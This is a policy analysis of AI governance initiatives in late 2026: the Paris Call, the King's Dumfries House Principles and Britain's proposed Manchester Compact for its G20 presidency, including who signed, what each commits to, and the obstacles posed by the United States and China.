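Defenders of a small coalition argue that waiting for every major power means accepting whatever the most reluctant one allows. The G20's Carolina Principles had the support of both the United States and China, but do not mention AI. The Paris signatories could agree on incident alerts, liability and independent evaluation because neither the United States nor China had to approve the wording.

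A senior figure familiar with Britain's G20 plan made the same argument for it, calling for something close to a "coalition of the willing", according to a Politico report relayed by Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Another source said that success would be a huge victory for middle powers. The report also compares the plan with the coalition supporting Ukraine, which had worked for almost two years on a post-war security arrangement that did not yet exist. Willing governments still have to agree on details, and they may be willing only because nobody has asked them for much.

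A small start can also attract companies that distrust the largest developers. In September, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, criticised Amodei's request to relax competition law so that companies could cooperate on safety. He feared that a few Silicon Valley companies would set the standard and "pull up the ladder behind them". He wanted governments and others involved. Two months later, Cohere and Anthropic signed the same declaration. The involvement of governments and independent researchers may have helped, because it gave smaller companies some protection against rules designed by their biggest rivals.

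The Artemis Accords are the most encouraging precedent for a small start, but their signatories gained the prospect of working with NASA. The Paris Call has no comparable benefit reserved for signatories, because anybody will be able to read the repository. Early warnings could become one if signatories shared the more sensitive alerts only among themselves. But it would be hard to defend withholding a warning about a dangerous model from a country outside the Call if its people were also at risk. A better incentive might be a say in the common evaluation framework. Google would presumably rather influence that framework than inherit it from OpenAI and Anthropic.

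### What the small signatories add

The signatures of Finland, Norway, Bahrain, Sierra Leone and the Netherlands do not increase coverage. These countries can still contribute in other ways, and some of the promises depend on governments rather than companies.

Norway and Finland are well placed to approach the fifteen governments that backed their September statement but were not among the first to sign the Call in Paris, and an invitation from them may seem less like a French diplomatic project. Germany would add political and economic weight. The United Arab Emirates would do more to widen the Call's coverage of AI developers, because G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are based there.

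Bahrain helps with that too. It was the only Arab country among the first signatories and, like the Emirates, had backed the September statement, so it can make the case to a neighbour as a fellow Gulf state. Sierra Leone gives the Call a supporter in Africa. In return, both governments got a place in a meeting with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and potentially some influence over how evaluators test models. A small ministry would rarely get either by asking a developer directly.

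A country without a frontier developer may still have influence because it has something that developers need. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that chip manufacturers need to produce the most advanced AI chips. The Dutch government did not offer to restrict exports of these machines to enforce the Call, and threatening to do so would hurt its own industry and anger Washington.

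All these governments can also change their own laws. A Norwegian court could award damages for harm that a foreign model caused in Norway, and Finnish officials could pass on a warning from an employee who was afraid to approach her own government. When buying AI systems, the signatories could favour developers that publish in the repository, as Bogen and colleagues proposed for reports under the Hiroshima code. The Call doesn't require this preference.

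## The Dumfries House Principles and the proposed Manchester Compact

Google, Amazon and Nvidia were not among the first signatories of the Paris Call in November 2026. Less than a month later, all three were among the companies behind the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements about responsible AI that grew out of talks King Charles had started. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to win over the American and Chinese governments as well. He has proposed a Manchester Compact, which G20 leaders would approve at their summit in November 2027.

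### From Dumfries House to Buckingham Palace

In September 2026 the King invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity, the King's Foundation. The guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026).

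Not everyone agreed with Charles, the host. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), he asked whether the world needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". Huang replied that each company was responsible for deploying its systems safely, and opposed a coordinated pause. Days later, Huang told an interviewer that if laboratories can't make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down".

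The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions between American and European leaders, then ran confidential talks through the autumn. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part, along with officials, academics and charities. The King later spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". Outsiders don't know what the disagreements were about or who gave way.

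Ditchley published the five-page text on 4 December, the day of a reception at Buckingham Palace. The guests included Burnham, Hassabis, web inventor Tim Berners-Lee and the Vatican's ambassador, according to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*.

### What the principles ask

Several of the ten headings are too broad to break. The first, for example, calls AI "an essential engine of human progress". The more demanding material is in the text under the headings.

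One principle, on human accountability "where stakes are ultimate", requires that humans make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty. Merely signing off a machine's choice doesn't count. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) adds, citing Politico, that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions in health, justice, education and security. Hospitals, courts and armies, rather than frontier developers, would have to carry out most of what this principle requires.

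Another principle is that power carries responsibility and should be accountable. No person, company or country should gain unchecked power through AI, and "technical power confers no right to govern". Strikingly, some of the most powerful AI companies helped write this, but the published accounts contain no test for when a company has too much power.

The principles also call for prudence at the frontier and for developers to address "potential existential risks". They state that red lines on biological weapons, AI that copies itself and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement, and that anyone who builds dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held to account. This leaves the hardest part, agreeing on the red lines, to governments. Until they do, a company can support the passage without holding back any model, whereas the Seoul commitments at least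 made each company set its own thresholds.

The text is just as open to interpretation on liability. Under it, developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" (quoted in The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026), but a court would have to decide what is proportionate.

### Whether any company signed

Reports differ on whether the companies signed. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "signatories", citing the BBC. But the BBC's headline, as Thesis9 lists it, was that tech giants "agree to" ten rules. Freedom Bunker also cites the BBC for the companies' agreement, but states that none has formally signed. Faisal reports that the document has no list of signatories.

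Royal sources told the Press Association that the companies had shown voluntary support by helping with the drafting and attending the reception. The sources would surely have mentioned any signatures, so it seems very likely that the companies took part and praised the result but that none signed. Their participation was the loosest kind, well short of what they did at Seoul.

Some companies also supported the principles more visibly than others. Hassabis spoke at the launch, and George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, supplied a statement. Huang, who had just been through a difficult hearing in Congress, did not attend. The National notes that Anthropic sent its head of global affairs to the September meeting and a regional policy leader to the December one.

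The lack of signatures makes the principles harder to use against a company. Thesis9 argues that campaigners, journalists and regulators now have something concrete to quote if, for example, a company builds a product that leaves people no way to appeal to a human. But the company could reply that it attended a reception and never accepted that clause, and outsiders couldn't prove otherwise.

### Why companies came to a king and a charity

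ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI on why the King could gather these companies. Rogoyski says that an invitation to Buckingham Palace has "a certain sort of cachet", and that Britain has a long history in AI but is not competing with the United States or China for the lead. WSOC-TV adds that a monarch can bring people together outside party politics.

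A convener outside government is also less likely to alarm companies. Meta complained that the EU's code went beyond the law behind it, and any company may suspect that a government's voluntary code will later become compulsory. Ditchley can't regulate anyone and said that it was not trying to design a regulatory system. Hassabis said at the launch that he valued an initiative that "looks beyond regulation", according to Khaleej Times. The American government objects to international bodies with authority over its companies, but it had little reason to object to this initiative.

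The King's initiative had some government involvement, since Narayan attended the first meeting and Burnham the second. But an official told Politico, as relayed by Enikos, that the momentum came largely from the King himself, so Downing Street had apparently not asked him to conduct diplomacy on its behalf.

Privacy probably helped too, because in a confidential discussion an executive can admit a weakness or accept a rival's wording without worrying about headlines or investors. The companies also had all autumn to consider the text, whereas France gave only a few days' notice of the Paris meeting. If Google and Amazon stayed out of the Paris Call because their lawyers needed more time, a slower process would have solved that problem.

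This evidence is limited because taking part required little of the companies. All six had already signed the Seoul commitments, and published accounts name nobody from Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer among the participants. The companies missing from Paris were not especially wary of codes either. In September, while the talks on the principles were under way, Google and Nvidia signed the White House accord, whose commitments are considerably more demanding. Royal prestige brought together a group of companies that no other text of that autumn included in full, but it did not bring in the developers that are hardest to recruit.

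### What the process gives up

The principles require no reporting, and nobody checks what the companies do. Even Responsible Care, the chemical industry's weak early code, required its members to assess themselves every year. A careless developer could have attended the reception and gained the same reputation from it as a careful one. King and Lenox's "smoke screen" warning about common codes applies more strongly when joining requires nothing.

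Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles. But he told the BBC that recent cyberattacks and warnings about encryption showed that companies can't continue acting as if they alone decide what happens. He also complained that governments were courting AI companies with incentives while the companies warned about their own products.

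Because the document has no signatures, companies' lawyers have less reason to weaken its wording, and it can be more candid about power and existential risk than most government declarations have been. It may then influence later texts that require signatures. James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, called the launch "the beginning not the end of the AI story", and the King hoped for rapid and practical implementation.

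IT-Online quotes Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, as saying that implementation would require engineers to be clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, test and monitor systems as they change, and be able to intervene when something goes wrong. Ditchley could ask the participating companies to publish a short account of how they do these things. It has announced only that it will keep supporting international efforts with its partners.

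### What the Manchester Compact would contain

Burnham set out his ambition in September, before his first speech to the UN General Assembly. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called Britain a potential "honest broker" because of its expertise and its relations with the European Union, the United States and China. His model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, brought the large economies together to strengthen financial regulation.

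Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. As EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes it, the compact would be an international agreement on four guardrails:

- people can intervene when AI goes wrong;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents;
- someone independent checks that models are safe;
- safeguards prevent misuse.

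Enikos, following Politico, lists much the same first three points but gives maximising the technology's benefits as the fourth. The lists may differ because the plan is so new. A person familiar with the preparations told Politico that Burnham's team was still working on the four points the weekend before he presented them. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, thought they needed much more work.

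The first three guardrails closely resemble promises in the Paris Call, so the compact would add something mainly if it brought in governments outside the Call, above all the United States and China.

### The planned route to November 2027

| Date | What Britain plans or expects |
|---|---|
| Before the Miami summit | The AI Security Institute sets out standards for discussion |
| 14 and 15 December 2026 | Officials raise the guardrails privately in Miami, where Burnham takes over the G20 presidency from Trump |
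| December or January, then March 2027 | Leaders' representatives, known as sherpas, shape what the summit will try to agree |
| November 2027 | Leaders approve the compact in Manchester |

British officials don't expect much public progress in Miami. The United States is hosting, no separate session on technology is expected, and the war in Ukraine is likely to dominate. Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, predicted something "very high-level", such as a speech by Burnham, with detailed talks only in 2027. The G20 usually does such detailed work in working groups, such as its AI Task Force under South Africa's presidency. Britain would presumably need something similar, but its plans for one are not yet clear.

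This calendar is hard to reconcile with Burnham's own statement to the committee that AI had reached a "tipping point" and that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. A presidency can't easily hold its summit earlier, but it could publish parts of the compact as they are ready, beginning with a common form for reporting incidents.

Some people in the British government envisage two stages. The first would be technical standards, many already under discussion or in development, that AI companies could largely police themselves. The second would be a formal global deal on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. Andrew Strait, who led work on societal resilience at the AI Security Institute until August, expected fully developed standards to take years.

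The National reports that the government also wants to use its G20 presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing", which would not need every member's consent. It could move faster and ask for more, but its members would probably be much the same middle powers that backed the Nordic statement or the Paris Call, and Britain could have joined the latter in November. If Britain fell back on a coalition, its plan would lose what distinguishes it from the French one.

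### Britain's assets and obstacles

Holding the presidency lets Britain set the agenda, chair the meetings and decide when to circulate a draft. It also means the United States and China would work on the text from the start. Britain persuaded both countries to support the Bletchley declaration in 2023.

The AI Security Institute is Britain's other main asset. It tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, so Britain can offer other governments technical knowledge that few of them have. The latest budget set aside £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review. A state without a leading developer might well support the compact in return for the institute's help in judging the models that state buys, though Britain has not announced such an offer.

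The institute's access to models is less secure than its reputation suggests. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* cited reports in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Anthropic's reason is unclear, and it has since accepted the Paris Call's promise on independent evaluation. But if the reports are right, even a developer whose chief executive publicly asks for outside evaluation can refuse it to Britain's institute. Unlike the EU's AI Office, the institute relies on developers' cooperation. Independent checks are one of the compact's four guardrails, so other governments may reasonably ask how Britain would secure them at home.

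American resistance is the largest obstacle. Trump has rejected international control of AI at the United Nations and called warnings of existential risk a "HOAX". Burnham has responded by promising him a measured approach. That could produce a text the United States would accept, since it has endorsed several that create no institution, including the G20's Carolina Principles. Burnham could also build on the White House accord, in which six American companies agreed to outside auditors. But a compact that only repeated the accord would change little for those companies.

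American politics could shift before Manchester. LaCasse reports that lawmakers are preparing for new debates on AI safety in the Democrat-led Congress that takes office in 2027. A federal law on testing or incident reports would make it much easier for the administration to accept the same duties internationally, but there is no guarantee that one will pass by November.

Getting China's consent is a separate problem. China endorsed the Carolina Principles, which protect national sovereignty, and it may accept guardrails that each government applies in its own way. It is less likely to let foreigners check its developers' models. Britain's closeness to Washington may also count against it as a broker. On the day of his UN speech, Burnham announced a partnership between British and American defence officials on military AI, which may help him with Trump but gives Beijing reason to doubt Britain's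 neutrality.

Some of the doubts come from Burnham's own side. One of his Labour MPs told Politico that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Burnham's government abolished its technology department in the summer, and one official had the impression that he cared little about AI when he took office in July. His allies deny that he raised the subject to give the committee some news. Another source told Politico that a large cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November convinced him the threat was serious.

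He has since begun approaching the companies directly. He telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis two days before the hearing, and expected to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI soon. Their support would help, and the Dumfries House text supports his case because it already says that the gravest red lines need international agreement. But all three companies were already taking part in other codes. The US and Chinese governments will decide whether the compact covers more of frontier development than the Paris Call does.
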